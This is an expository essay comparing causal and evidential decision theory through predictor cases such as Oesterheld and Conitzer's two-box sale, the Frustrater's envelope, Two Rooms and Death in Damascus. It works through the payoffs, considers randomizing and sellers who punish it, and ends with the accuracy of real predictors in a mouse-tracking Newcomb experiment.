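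Deliberating to an equilibrium can prevent a certain loss in other cases. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz discusses one such case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Pressing a button costs an agent $1 if a predictor predicted that he would press it and pays him $1 if she predicted that he wouldn't. He can then bet that her prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. He takes the bet if he thinks she is more than 75 per cent accurate. If he presses and bets, he loses $0.50 whatever she predicted.

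Suppose he starts out 70 per cent confident that she predicted he would press. Not pressing and then betting has a causal expected value of 0.3 × $0.50 − 0.7 × $1.50 = −$0.90, so pressing looks better, since it loses only $0.50. But as he comes to expect that he won't press, he becomes confident that she predicted this, and he can then expect to gain $0.50 by not pressing. Schwarz thinks he should choose the best equilibrium available, which is not pressing. A causal theory that accepts any equilibrium might permit him to press and lose the $0.50, though Schwarz thinks even this is debatable.

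Schwarz finds Gallow's swap more troubling. The agent has no stable first choice among the three boxes. If the predictor can't foresee which one he will name, he should think all three predictions equally likely. The swap is then worth nothing by the causal formula, so he keeps his box. But if she can foresee his choice, he should pay to swap. Swapping remains the better option even after he has decided on it, so at that stage he has no reason to stay undecided. Schwarz conceded this and called it worrying when Gallow raised the case in the comments on his *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*.

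### Should earlier and later selves agree?

On Monday, the buyer wants to refuse both boxes on Tuesday, but on Tuesday he buys one. Philosophers call this dynamic inconsistency. In one common formulation, a theory is dynamically consistent if an agent who may choose a plan at the start may still choose the rest of it after carrying out the earlier steps.

A causal theorist can reply that people at different times may rightly disagree. A causal maximizer who would have paid before the prediction to bind himself to one-boxing can explain that he takes both boxes afterward because he can no longer influence their contents.

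Evidential maximizers change their minds in the same way when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. They would pay to bind themselves to one-boxing before they look, because doing so would be evidence that the million is there. Once they have seen what is in the boxes, they take both, because their choice is no longer evidence about the contents.

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept both explanations but think neither helps the Monday buyer. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the buyer can't influence the boxes on either day, and he learns nothing about them in between. His valuation changes only because the purchase has become his present choice. They also note that defenders of an inconsistency usually argue that nobody can use it to take the agent's money, but here the seller can.

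They do urge caution about judging a theory by cases with several decisions, and *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) gives another reason for caution. It argues that, under the assumptions about belief that support these charges of inconsistency, any decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar problem. If so, inconsistency alone can't show that causal decision theory is worse than its rivals. None of this affects the single box sale, which involves only one decision.

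Gallow, who defends a version of causal decision theory, accepts that its followers will lose the $60. He points out that evidential maximizers also end up predictably poorer in some sequences of decisions. His main reply is that an agent who can't bind his future selves resembles a group of people who can't coordinate. Herders who share a pasture can ruin it even though each of them acts rationally, and an agent's successive selves can lose him money in the same way.

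Schwarz objects that this can't happen to people who all care only about the total good of the group. The agent's earlier and later selves both want the agent to end up with as much money as possible, so their interests don't conflict. He thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem, with a setup that favours evidential maximizers. Suppose the predictor is reliable and expects an evidential maximizer and a causal maximizer to both name A. She leaves A empty if she expects the evidential maximizer to keep it, but puts the bill in A if she expects the causal maximizer to swap it for B. The causal maximizer therefore already has the worse box when the assistant makes the offer.

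Schwarz's objection to the comparison with herders seems right, but his own comparison with Newcomb's problem is weaker than it looks. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can say that the million was never there for him to take. In Gallow's case, one box always holds $100, one holds a bill for $100 and one is empty, and both agents can choose any of them. Schwarz grants that the causal maximizer's options are no worse at the start. As Gallow points out, someone indifferent between keeping and swapping would make more money in the same environment.

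### Choosing a policy in advance

Gallow adds that a theorist of either kind could hold that an agent should form the best plan at the start and stick to it. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a causal version of this idea, in which the buyer follows on Tuesday the policy he would have bound himself to on Monday. His four possible policies are to pay the fee, buy B1, buy B2 or buy nothing. Whatever the seller predicted, buying nothing leaves him $0.20 better off than paying the fee, so he never pays it.

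But the buyer still refuses to pay the fee and buys a box. The seller had already filled the boxes when the buyer chose his policy, so by the causal formula at least one of the two buying policies still has an expected value of $0.50 or more. Buying a box loses him $0.25 on average, which is $0.05 more than the fee would have cost. The original offer involves only one decision, so choosing a policy in advance makes no difference there.

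Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that an agent gets the same causal values from evaluating one act at a time as from evaluating a whole policy, if he treats his future acts as interventions, which are no evidence about anything else. Oesterheld and Conitzer's Monday buyer instead predicts what he will do on Tuesday and treats it as evidence. If he treated Tuesday's purchase as an intervention, he would value the sale at $0.50 or more on Monday too, so he would refuse to pay the fee and then buy a box.

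It is also unclear how far in advance the agent should choose his policy. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine someone who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, has his brain scanned by a predictor on Friday, and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If he follows the policy he would have bound himself to before his first decision, he one-boxes, because binding himself on Thursday could still have influenced the scan. Without the peppermint offer, his first decision would have come after the scan, and he would have taken both boxes. Few causal theorists would accept that being offered a peppermint could change which boxes he should take.

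They raise a similar problem about the opt-out fee. Suppose the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account, beliefs and decision theory, makes Monday's decision. If both are ordinary causal maximizers, she pays the $0.20 to keep him out of the sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer say they don't know what the policy version should recommend to her, since the plan she would want to choose includes a decision that is her husband's to make.

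## A sure $40 against two boxes filled by a predictor

In the two-box sale, a buyer who declines keeps his money but gains nothing. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, describe a similar case in which the safe option pays. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The boxes hold $100 between them, which a predictor called the Frustrater divided yesterday. If she predicted that he would take one box, she put all $100 in the other. If she predicted that he would take the envelope, she put $50 in each box. He knows all of this, and he can't choose at random.

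| | She predicted A | She predicted B | She predicted the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| He takes A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| He takes B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| He takes the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

### Why a causal maximizer refuses the envelope

The two boxes together hold $100 in every column. The causal expected values of A and B therefore add up to $100 whatever probabilities the agent gives the three predictions, so at least one of them is $50 or more. If he thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she predicted A, 20 per cent that she predicted B and 10 per cent that she predicted the envelope, A is worth $25 to him and B is worth $75.

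So he leaves the $40, and he would leave any envelope holding less than $50. As in the box sale, the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect his choice, so if she is never wrong, he gets nothing.

### How accurate the Frustrater must be

An evidential maximizer values a box by what he expects it to hold given that he takes it. Let p be the probability that the Frustrater is right about someone who takes a box. Her accuracy about people who take the envelope doesn't matter, because they get $40 anyway. When she is right, his box is empty. When she is wrong, it holds $100 if she predicted the other box and $50 if she predicted the envelope, so the value of p above which he prefers the envelope depends on which mistake she makes.

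| Her wrong predictions about box-takers | Average contents of the box he takes | The envelope pays more when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| All name the other box | $100 × (1 − p) | 0.60 |
| Half name the other box, half the envelope | $75 × (1 − p) | 0.47 |
| All name the envelope | $50 × (1 − p) | 0.20 |

If the predictor is right half the time, a box is worth $50, $37.50 or $25 on average, depending on the row. An agent who knows only her accuracy can't tell whether the $40 envelope is the better choice. This difficulty doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem, which has only two options, so a wrong prediction must be the other one.

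A different figure does settle the matter. Let o be the probability that she predicted the other box, given that he takes this one. His box then holds on average

100 × o + 50 × (1 − p − o) = 50 × (1 − (p − o)) dollars.

This is less than $40 when p − o is more than 0.2, meaning that she names the box he takes more than 20 percentage points more often than the one he leaves. If the envelope contains E dollars, the gap must exceed 1 − E/50, which is 2 percentage points for $49 and 50 for $25.

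Against a Frustrater who is right 90 per cent of the time and whose errors divide evenly between the other two options, a causal maximizer averages $7.50, which is $32.50 less than the sure $40. The maximizer forgoes that money but doesn't lose any to the predictor. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that this case isn't set up to produce an expected financial loss, unlike their own, in which the agent buys similar boxes.

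Spencer and Wells think the same structure occurs in ordinary life. A commuter can go home by ferry or by one of two highways. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but he doesn't know which is which today. Because commuters think alike, whichever highway he chooses is probably the congested one. With these times, a causal maximizer who thinks each highway equally likely to be clear would take the ferry, because he would expect either highway to be slower. He would drive only if the clear highway saved more time than the congested one lost. For example, if the ferry takes 60 minutes, the clear highway 30 and the congested one 80, he expects a highway to take 55 minutes and drives. But the ferry is faster on average if the highway that people like him choose is congested more than 60 per cent of the time.

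### The argument for the envelope

Spencer and Wells believe that a rational agent must take the envelope, but also that he should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They therefore can't argue for taking the envelope on the grounds that people who take it end up richer, since one-boxers end up richer too.

Their main argument is that a quantity, such as causal expected value, can guide an agent only if he can know which option he will choose and also know that this option maximizes the quantity. A two-boxer can know both things, because being confident that he will take both boxes doesn't change which option is worth more. An agent facing the Frustrater can't know both because, like the buyer in the box sale, he prefers the other box as soon as he settles on one. He can maximize causal expected value only by accident, so Spencer and Wells conclude that it is irrelevant to what he should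 do.

They compare the agent to a firefighter who worked out the expected value of entering a building by each of three doors but lost her notes. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that the others scored 0 and 10, but not which was which. She should take the middle door, although she knows that it doesn't maximize expected value. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because the firefighter has forgotten some of her values, whereas the agent knows his causal values at each moment and finds that they change when he acts on them.

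The second argument is about opportunity and uses a variant called the Semi-Frustrater. An agent presses a white or a black button and gets whatever is in the matching box. The predictor has left empty the box she expected him to choose and put $100 in the other. He gets an extra $5 if he presses with his right hand. But she has scanned only half of his brain, so she correctly predicts 90 per cent of right-handed presses and only 50 per cent of left-handed ones.

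Pressing with the right hand pays 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15 on average, and pressing with the left pays $50. The left hand does better whenever her accuracy about right-handed presses exceeds her accuracy about left-handed ones by more than 5 percentage points. Yet whichever button he presses and whatever she predicted, using the right hand pays $5 more. Spencer and Wells say that he should use his left hand, so they reject the principle that it is never rational to choose an option when another would certainly have paid more. Most two-boxers base their argument on that principle. Spencer and Wells replace it with the claim that an agent must choose the best-paying option if he can know which one it is and would still know this after deciding on it. Their replacement still requires taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

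Every agent in the Semi-Frustrater chooses in a room that contains $105, so right-handers can't say, as two-boxers do, that the money was never there for them. The same is true in the original case, where every room contains $140. A box-taker who leaves with nothing could usually have had $100 from the other box, while an envelope-taker could usually have had no more than $50. If the box-taker objects that he didn't know which box was full, he is giving a reason to prefer the envelope.

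Still, it is hard to find a general theory that recommends both taking two boxes and taking the envelope. *Newcomb, Frustrated*, by Borchert and Spencer, combines the two problems. The agent may take either box, take the envelope for free or pay $20 for it. The boxes contain $200 in total, which the first predictor has divided between them in the usual way. A second predictor has added $40 to the envelope and $40 to each box if she predicted that the agent would pay.

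With perfect predictors, an evidential maximizer pays, because he expects $60 from paying, $40 from the free envelope and nothing from a box. A causal maximizer takes a box. Someone who two-boxes and avoids frustrated boxes should apparently take the envelope for free, but neither theory recommends this, nor does any weighted average of the two values. If the second predictor is imperfect, the evidential maximizer prefers paying to taking the free envelope only if that predictor is more than 75 per cent accurate. This threshold follows from the usual Newcomb formula, since he gives up $20 for $40 that depends on the prediction, a payoff ratio of 0.5.

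### Solomon's risk-averse causal agent

According to Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, the envelope appeals to people because it is safe. A causal theorist can accept this without counting the choice as evidence about what the boxes contain.

He means risk aversion beyond what the diminishing value of money explains. Suppose one lottery pays 1 unit of utility for certain, and another pays 2 units with probability 0.1, 1 unit with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. The second pays 1.09 units on average, but many people think it reasonable to prefer the sure unit. Ordinary expected utility theory rules out this preference, because the payoffs are already in units of utility.

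The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory allows it. In this theory, an option's value is its worst payoff plus each step up to a better payoff multiplied by r(x), where x is the probability of doing at least that well and the function r describes the agent's attitude to risk. If r(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², an even chance of a gain counts for only a quarter of the gain. The theory is causal as long as it uses the probabilities of states that the act can't affect.

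Solomon applies this second function to an agent who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and a 25 per cent chance that she predicted each box. Either box then gives him at least $50 with probability 0.75 and $100 with probability 0.25, so its value is

50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = $31.25.

He takes the $40. A risk-neutral causal maximizer with the same beliefs values each box at $50 and refuses it.

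Solomon grants that this doesn't make the envelope the only rational choice for everyone. Some agents are too tolerant of risk to prefer it, and almost any agent will prefer a box if he is sure enough that the Frustrater predicted the envelope, since each box then almost certainly holds $50. Under Solomon's formula, if the agent gives the envelope prediction a probability of e and divides the rest equally between the boxes, each box is worth 25 × (1 + e²) dollars, which reaches the envelope's $40 when e is about 0.775.

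This causes trouble when the predictor is good, because deciding to take the envelope is evidence that she predicted it. If she is right 90 per cent of the time, an agent who has decided on the envelope values each box at $45.25 and so wants to switch to a box. With this attitude to risk, he can settle on the envelope only if her accuracy is below 77.5 per cent. A more cautious agent could settle on it against a better predictor, but even the most cautious agent could not do so against a perfect one, because once he decided on the envelope he would be certain that each box held $50.

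Solomon deals with this by letting the agent deliberate until it reaches an equilibrium. At 90 per cent accuracy, with errors split evenly, the agent is then indifferent between all three options, and is about 85 per cent likely to take the envelope and about 7 per cent likely to take each box. Solomon concludes that taking the envelope can be rational and that rational agents will probably do it. A causal theorist who thinks risk aversion about utility is irrational can instead dismiss the envelope's appeal as the same mistake people make about lotteries.

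A drawback of Solomon's explanation is that it doesn't depend on the predictor. Suppose someone had tossed a fair coin to decide which box got the $100. The risk-averse agent would value each box at $25 and take the envelope, although either box would pay $50 on average. Solomon would accept this. He says risk is the only reason a causal theorist can have for refusing the boxes, because refusing them on the grounds that people who take them average less than $40 would be evidential reasoning.

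Suppose, as Borchert and Spencer do, that the boxes share $200 and the envelope still holds $40. They think the envelope is as attractive as before, since the predictor frustrates box-takers just as much. But Solomon's agent now values at least one box at $50 or more, whatever he believes, so he always takes a box. If he thought each box had an even chance of holding the $200, he would take the envelope only if he counted that chance as less than one in five. If people would still take the envelope against a highly accurate predictor, then risk aversion of the kind in Solomon's example can't be the whole explanation. An evidential maximizer takes the envelope if the predictor is right more than 80 per cent of the time when her errors all name the other box, or more than 73.3 per cent when they divide evenly between the other box and the envelope.

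### Two Rooms

In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer adds an earlier choice because some causal theorists don't share his intuition about the envelope. In Two Rooms, the agent gets $35 if he enters the first room and faces the Frustrater if he enters the second. The Frustrater has already predicted what the agent would take there.

A causal maximizer knows that he would take a box if he entered the second room. He values that future choice as an outside observer would, like the buyer who paid on Monday to avoid Tuesday's sale. In one of Spencer's examples, the box he would take has a 64 per cent chance of being empty, a 20 per cent chance of holding $50 and a 16 per cent chance of holding $100. Its expected value is $26, which is less than the sure $40 in the first room, so he enters the first room.

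The accuracy at which the agent starts to prefer the first room again depends on the predictor's errors. It is 65 per cent if she always predicts the other box when she is wrong, 53.3 per cent if her errors are split evenly between the other box and the envelope, and 30 per cent if she always predicts the envelope. Above that accuracy, he gets $35 when he could have taken $40 in the second room. Spencer calls this exploitation, but the agent only forgoes $5, and nobody takes money from him.

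Spencer's argument rests on what he calls the Guaranteed Principle, not on the loss. This principle holds that a rational agent always prefers a decision in which some option is sure to pay a given sum to one in which every option pays less, because extra options can't harm someone who will choose well among them. The second room has an option that is sure to pay $40, and every option in the first pays $35, so by this principle a rational agent prefers the second. Spencer agrees that a causal maximizer is sensible to choose the first room, given what the maximizer would do in the second, but he thinks the fault lies in needing protection from one's own choice.

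He also considers the defence that an agent's successive selves are like the players in a prisoner's dilemma. He accepts it for some other sequences of choices, but here the two selves have no conflict. If both think the boxes equally likely to hold the $100 and value complete plans causally, they agree that entering the second room is worth $50 if the agent then takes a box and $40 if it takes the envelope, and that the first room is worth $35.

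A causal theorist could let the agent choose a complete plan at the start. The agent would then enter the second room and satisfy the principle, but he would enter it to take a box. If the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time and otherwise names the other box, the agent would average $20 instead of $35. Spencer rejects this defence because he thinks an agent can choose only what to do now.

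According to Gallow, Joyce defends causal decision theory in such cases by saying that the agent should deliberate until he is indifferent between the two risky options and then pick one without further reasoning. Gallow objects that the agent still hasn't picked when he becomes indifferent, and he can foresee that his pick will probably go badly. Causal theorists consider this kind of evidence when they evaluate a future pick from outside the room, and Gallow can't see why they should ignore it just before the pick.

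Solomon answers Spencer by returning to risk aversion. If the agent would take the envelope in the second room, he expects $40 there and enters it. This works for an agent who can settle on the envelope, but not for the agent in Solomon's 90 per cent example if he acts on his equilibrium probabilities. He then takes a box about 15 per cent of the time and usually finds it empty. This makes the second room worth $35.21 on average, barely more than the $35 in the first, and only about $30 by his own risk-weighted formula, so he too would choose the first room. To prefer the second, he would have to be at least 93 per cent likely to take the envelope.

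Solomon acknowledges that causal theorists who reject risk aversion can't use his answer, and that it isn't obvious how they could explain away the intuition against entering the first room. He suggests they might treat the case as another example of causal decision theory's known difficulties with sequences of choices. If that fails, he thinks Two Rooms may be a reason to accept the risk-weighted theory.

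## Choosing by a coin the predictor cannot foresee

In the box sale and the Frustrater's game, the agent isn't allowed a random device whose result the predictor can't foresee. With such a device, he could protect himself even from a predictor who is never wrong about people who choose without one. In *Dicing with Death* (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed imagined one for sale and argued that causal decision theory fails because a causal maximizer won't buy it.

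### Death in Damascus

Ahmed started from Death in Damascus, a case the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. Death has already predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and must look for him in the predicted city. The man survives if he is in the other one. In Ahmed's version, a merchant offers, for a fee, to toss a coin to decide where the man goes. Death can foresee whether the man will buy the toss, but not how the coin will land.

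Suppose survival is worth 100 to the man, death is worth nothing and the toss costs x. If Death is right with probability p about people who choose for themselves, choosing a city is worth 100 × (1 − p) on average. The coin sends the man to the safe city half the time wherever Death is, so buying the toss is worth 50 − x. It is the better option when

p > 0.5 + x/100.

If Death is right 75 per cent of the time and the toss costs 10, the man can expect 25 without the coin and 40 with it.

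| Fee | Value of buying the toss | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 51% |
| 10 | 40 | 60% |
| 25 | 25 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 90% |

A causal maximizer refuses the toss at any of these fees, for the same reason he refuses the Frustrater's envelope. Whatever he believes, the causal values of the two cities add up to 100, so the city with the higher value is worth at least 50, while the toss is worth only 50 − x.

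Ahmed values survival at 10 and charges an arbitrarily small fee d for the coin, figures that Lu reproduces in *On Dicing with Death*. The toss is then worth 5 − d, and one of the cities is worth at least 5. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, value survival at $1,000 and charge $1 for the coin, so the toss is worth $499 and the better city at least $500. At those prices, an evidential maximizer buys the toss if Death is right more than 50.1 per cent of the time. Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even committed causal theorists would refuse it against a perfect predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the causal maximizer knows he has an even chance of surviving if he buys the coin and none if he doesn't, yet concludes that the coin is worthless.

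### Lu's defence of the causal maximizer

Lu accepts the proof but denies that buying the toss is the only rational choice. One reason is that the man may not need to pay. Like the box buyer, he can't settle on either option, so he ends his deliberation evenly undecided between the cities and certain not to buy the toss. Harper thought that such a man has in effect turned himself into a chance device. If so, he can already choose at random without buying the toss. Lu adds that the man could also toss the penny he would have paid.

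The man shouldn't pay for the merchant's coin if he can toss an equally unpredictable one for free, but Ahmed assumes that Death can foresee everything except the merchant's coin. A method that seems random to the man may not be random to Death. Neal gives the example of choosing by whether the digits of one's phone number add up to an even number. The chooser doesn't know the result until he does the sum, but someone who knows his method and his number can work it out in advance.

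Lu also doubts that Death could foresee how the man will break the tie. Lu argues that past behaviour is a poor guide because the man has never been in this situation, and that a simulation of his reasoning would only reproduce his indecision because he has no reason to prefer either city. But a simulation that included whatever breaks the tie would break it in the same way. The objection about past behaviour is stronger against a nearly infallible Death than against a less accurate one. If the fee is 1, Death needs to be right only slightly more than 51 per cent of the time, and a slight tendency to stay put might make the man that predictable.

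Lu suspects that people who would buy the coin are imagining a different situation, and illustrates the difference with two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99 per cent of the penalties he faces, and the kicker has a gadget that chooses his direction at random as he strikes the ball but leaves a small scar on his hand. In the first case, the goalkeeper decides where to dive by watching the kicker's movements, so the kicker should obviously use the gadget. In the second, the goalkeeper picks a side when the kicker steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that the gadget would then scar the kicker without helping him score, and that Death is like the second goalkeeper.

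But kickers who choose for themselves still score only 1 per cent of the time against the second goalkeeper. Those who use the gadget score half the time if he can't foresee what it will do. The two cases separate the causal reason for randomizing from the evidential one, but they don't show that the evidential reason is bad.

Lu concedes that causal maximizers will do badly if Ahmed's case is possible and they can't randomize for free, but blames the bad situation Death has put them in. Two-boxers give much the same reply about Newcomb's problem, but it is less convincing in the Damascus case, where one city is safe and the other deadly whether or not the man buys the coin toss.

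Schwarz replied to Ahmed in a 2017 post also called *Dicing with death*. He points out that the comparison between the two theories depends on what Death can foresee. The table puts his results on the scale used above, assuming that Death is otherwise a perfect predictor.

| What Death can foresee | Causal maximizer | Evidential maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 50 | 50 − x |
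| The coin only | 50 | 0 |
| How indecision ends only | 0 | 50 − x |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows seem to favour the causal maximizer only because the evidential maximizer doesn't use his own indecision as a free coin. If he could, he would value it at 50 and use it too.

The third row is Ahmed's case, where Schwarz thinks no option is stable under deliberation. Buying the toss is unstable too, because a man who is sure he will toss the coin thinks he would have an even chance of survival in either city without paying. In Schwarz's more vivid version, the man loses his arms if he tosses the coin. If he expects to toss, going straight to Aleppo seems to offer the same chance of survival with his arms intact. Schwarz nevertheless ranks deciding to toss as the best of the unstable choices.

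### Tossing a coin in the box sale

A coin is even more useful to the box buyer. Suppose the seller expects him to take one of the two boxes, so she leaves that one empty and fills the other. If he tosses a fair coin to choose between them, he gets the full box half the time, and his average gain per purchase is

V/2 − c,

where V is the prize and c the price. With a $3 prize and a $1 price he gains $0.50, however accurate the seller is about people who don't toss coins. To be sure of selling to a causal maximizer, she has to set the prize above 2c, and at any such prize the coin-tosser makes money. An evidential maximizer, who would otherwise decline, should toss the coin and buy. He would pay up to $0.50 for the toss. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that their original offer isn't a reliable way to take money from someone who randomizes. The break-even figures here and below are calculations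 from their payoffs.

A buyer might toss a coin only some of the time. Let m be the share of purchases for which he does, and suppose the seller can't foresee which ones they will be. She is right with probability p when he chooses for himself and half the time when he tosses, so her effective accuracy is

(1 − m) × p + m/2.

The predictor's edge over chance shrinks in proportion to the share of purchases the buyer decides by coin, m, so it halves if he tosses for half of them. With a $3 prize, she needs to be right two-thirds of the time to break even. If her accuracy when he doesn't toss, p, is 0.9, her effective accuracy falls to that level when m is about 0.58.

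| Accuracy when he doesn't toss | Share he must randomize, $3 prize | Share he must randomize, $2.10 prize |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33% | 90% |
| 90% | 58% | 94% |
| 100% | 67% | 95% |

If the buyer only occasionally tosses a coin, the seller can respond by lowering the prize. As the prize approaches $2, the share of purchases that the buyer must randomize approaches 100 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies when some buyers always toss a coin and the rest never do. With a $3 prize and 90 per cent accuracy, the seller makes an average of $0.70 on each predictable buyer and loses an average of $0.50 on each coin-tosser, so she profits only if more than about 42 per cent of her customers are predictable. With a $2.10 prize, she makes $0.79 on each predictable buyer and loses $0.05 on each coin-tosser, so she needs only about 6 per cent to be predictable. If she can recognise the coin-tossers,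 she can avoid these losses by refusing to serve them.

The coin also has to be close to fair. Suppose a buyer uses a device that picks B1 nine times in ten, and the seller knows this but can't foresee individual results. She always leaves B1 empty, is right 90 per cent of the time and makes $0.70 per sale on average when the prize is $3. To break even, the buyer would have to take the less likely box a third of the time.

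Neal uses a similar example to show that accuracy becomes ambiguous when people randomize. Half of the participants in Newcomb's problem take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half do so with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the groups apart, but can't foresee any individual's choice, is right 80 per cent of the time about one-boxers and about two-boxers. But a participant who has settled on a 0.8 chance of one-boxing can infer that the million is there, whichever choice his randomizing device gives him. He can therefore be certain that the predictor is right if he takes one box and wrong if he takes two.

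### Permission to randomize

Under the causal formula, the buyer never has a reason to prefer the coin. He values a fair toss at the average of what he thinks the two boxes are worth, which can't exceed the value of the better one. If he thinks one box is more likely to be full, he should buy that one. If he thinks they are equally likely to be full, he may toss a coin but doesn't have to. Icard's *Why Be Random?* describes this as the usual Bayesian view that randomizing is permissible only between options that look equally attractive.

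Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a buyer who always breaks ties alphabetically also follows orthodox causal decision theory, and the seller can take his money as before. The seller could also add a cent to B1 whatever she predicted. The buyer might then have no tie to break, and under orthodox causal decision theory he would have to buy the box he thinks is better.

Ratificationism is a stricter form of causal decision theory that can require randomizing. An agent may choose only a ratifiable option, one that still has the highest causal expected value once he knows that he will choose it. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. In the box sale, buying B1, buying B2 and declining are all unratifiable, as they were on Schwarz's version of the theory, but tossing a fair coin is ratifiable. If the buyer knows that he will toss it, he considers each box equally likely to be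 full, so buying either one outright is no better than tossing. If B1 contains an extra cent, he can make the boxes equally good again by slightly adjusting the odds of the toss.

Soares and Levinstein work through an adjustment of this kind in a version of Death in Damascus where survival is worth $1,000 and going to Aleppo costs $1. The man's deliberation settles when he is 50.05 per cent likely to stay. They assume he then decides by flipping a mental coin with those odds. But Death can foresee how the coin lands, so the man always dies, and nearly half the time he also pays $1 to travel.

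Causal theorists disagree about what an agent should do once his deliberation has settled in this way. According to Soares and Levinstein, James Joyce permits any of the balanced options, while Frank Arntzenius thinks causal decision theory tells the agent only what to believe about his choice. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that Arntzenius's approach often relies on a mistaken way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively defends a proposal by Joyce. In *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, Zollman (2020) considers several justifications for acting at random and concludes that randomizing is hard to make sense of without accepting some difficult consequences.

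Ratificationism doesn't help the man in Ahmed's case. If he knows that he will buy the toss, he can see that going straight to either city offers the same chance of survival without the fee, so buying the toss isn't ratifiable at any price. The same would be true if the box seller charged her customer a cent to use a coin, so a ratificationist randomizes only if it's free.

### Sellers who punish randomizing

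Nozick anticipated the problem in 1969, when he specified that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if the chooser randomizes. Neal considers this rule unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deciding. He also mentions an alternative from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the chooser's predicted probability of one-boxing. Under this rule, an evidential maximizer always one-boxes and a causal maximizer always two-boxes, although the predictor may be right only half the time about someone who tosses a fair coin.

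The box seller has a motive to punish buyers who randomize, because otherwise they take her money. She is responding to what the buyer does, whatever theory led him to do it, and he can always avoid the penalty by declining to buy. The penalty is therefore less arbitrary than a reward for always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet.

Oesterheld and Conitzer first consider a seller who fills neither box if she predicts that the buyer will randomize. She only has to foresee that he will use a coin, not how it will land, and they see no reason why this should be harder to predict than any other decision. With a $3 prize, a coin-tosser loses money on average if she foresees that he will use a coin more than a third of the times he does so. With a $2.10 prize, she needs to foresee it only about 5 per cent of the time.

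Tossing the coin is then no longer ratifiable, because a buyer who knows he will toss it expects both boxes to be empty and would rather decline. Declining isn't ratifiable either, because a seller who predicted it would have filled both boxes.

But the penalty can also stop the buyer from buying. The original proof relied on him knowing that at least one box was full. If he thinks there is a probability z that the seller predicted he would randomize, he knows only that the two boxes' probabilities of being full add up to at least 1 − z. The better box may then have only a (1 − z)/2 chance of being full, so with a $3 prize he may decline if z is at least 1/3.

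To be sure of a sale, the seller has to raise the prize above 2c/(1 − z), where z is the probability the buyer assigns to her having predicted that he would randomize. She therefore needs to know z. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest scaling the prize to the buyer's beliefs in this way. Suppose she is right with probability p about people who choose for themselves, and they find a full box whenever she is wrong. Then she can guarantee a sale and still profit only if z is less than 2p − 1, which is one half at 75 per cent accuracy.

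She could also detect randomizing by simulating the buyer twice, with a fresh toss each time, and leaving both boxes empty if the two runs differ. If he always buys a box chosen by a fair coin, the runs differ half the time, so the box he buys is full only a quarter of the time. With a $3 prize he loses $0.25 on average, the same as if he chose without a coin against a seller who is right 75 per cent of the time.

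A weakness of this method is that the buyer can also randomize whether to buy. If he declines about 53 per cent of the time and otherwise picks a box by a fair toss, each box is full a third of the time. Buying and declining are then equally good, so his mixture is ratifiable and he breaks even. To rule out every such mixture, the seller has to predict that he will randomize, and she can't always do that from a fixed number of simulated choices.

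Oesterheld and Conitzer's other seller watches the buyer while he chooses. If she sees him toss a coin, or detects the brain activity of someone reciting a counting rhyme, she removes the money from both boxes. She needs access to the boxes after he has begun to choose, but she doesn't need to know his beliefs. Because tossing the coin causes her to empty the boxes, a causal maximizer takes the penalty into account. If she is likely to catch him, he expects to lose about a dollar if he tosses the coin and buys a box, so he chooses a box himself, and she makes her usual profit.

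Even a small chance of being caught deters a causal maximizer from tossing the coin, because he never considers the toss better than buying the better box. An evidential maximizer would keep tossing at a $3 prize unless the predictor caught him more than a third of the time.

A causal theorist may object that nobody could reliably detect whether someone is randomizing in their head. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think such detection less realistic than predicting an ordinary choice. A ratificationist could instead insist that a rational agent can always randomize in secret. They reply that the ratificationist might as well call cases like Newcomb's problem impossible or irrelevant.

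## How accurate real predictors of people and programs are

Most of these cases don't need a very accurate predictor. The break-even accuracy is 50.05 per cent in the standard Newcomb problem. For the seller of two boxes, it is 66.7 per cent with a $3 prize and barely above 50 per cent with a lower one. A causal theorist could still dismiss all of these cases if nobody could predict choices well enough to set them up. Researchers have measured how accurate real predictors are in a few similar games.

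### Mouse movements and base rates

Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015), in *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, ran Newcomb's problem as an experiment and recorded how participants moved the mouse during the task explanation and the choice. They used these movements to predict 73 per cent of the choices before participants made them.

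The 73 per cent accuracy looks well above the thresholds, but it means little without the share of participants who one-boxed, which the one-page abstract doesn't give. If half of them one-boxed, one-boxers would be 46 percentage points more likely than two-boxers to get the million. If 73 per cent of them one-boxed, a predictor could have matched that accuracy by ignoring the mouse and always forecasting one-boxing.

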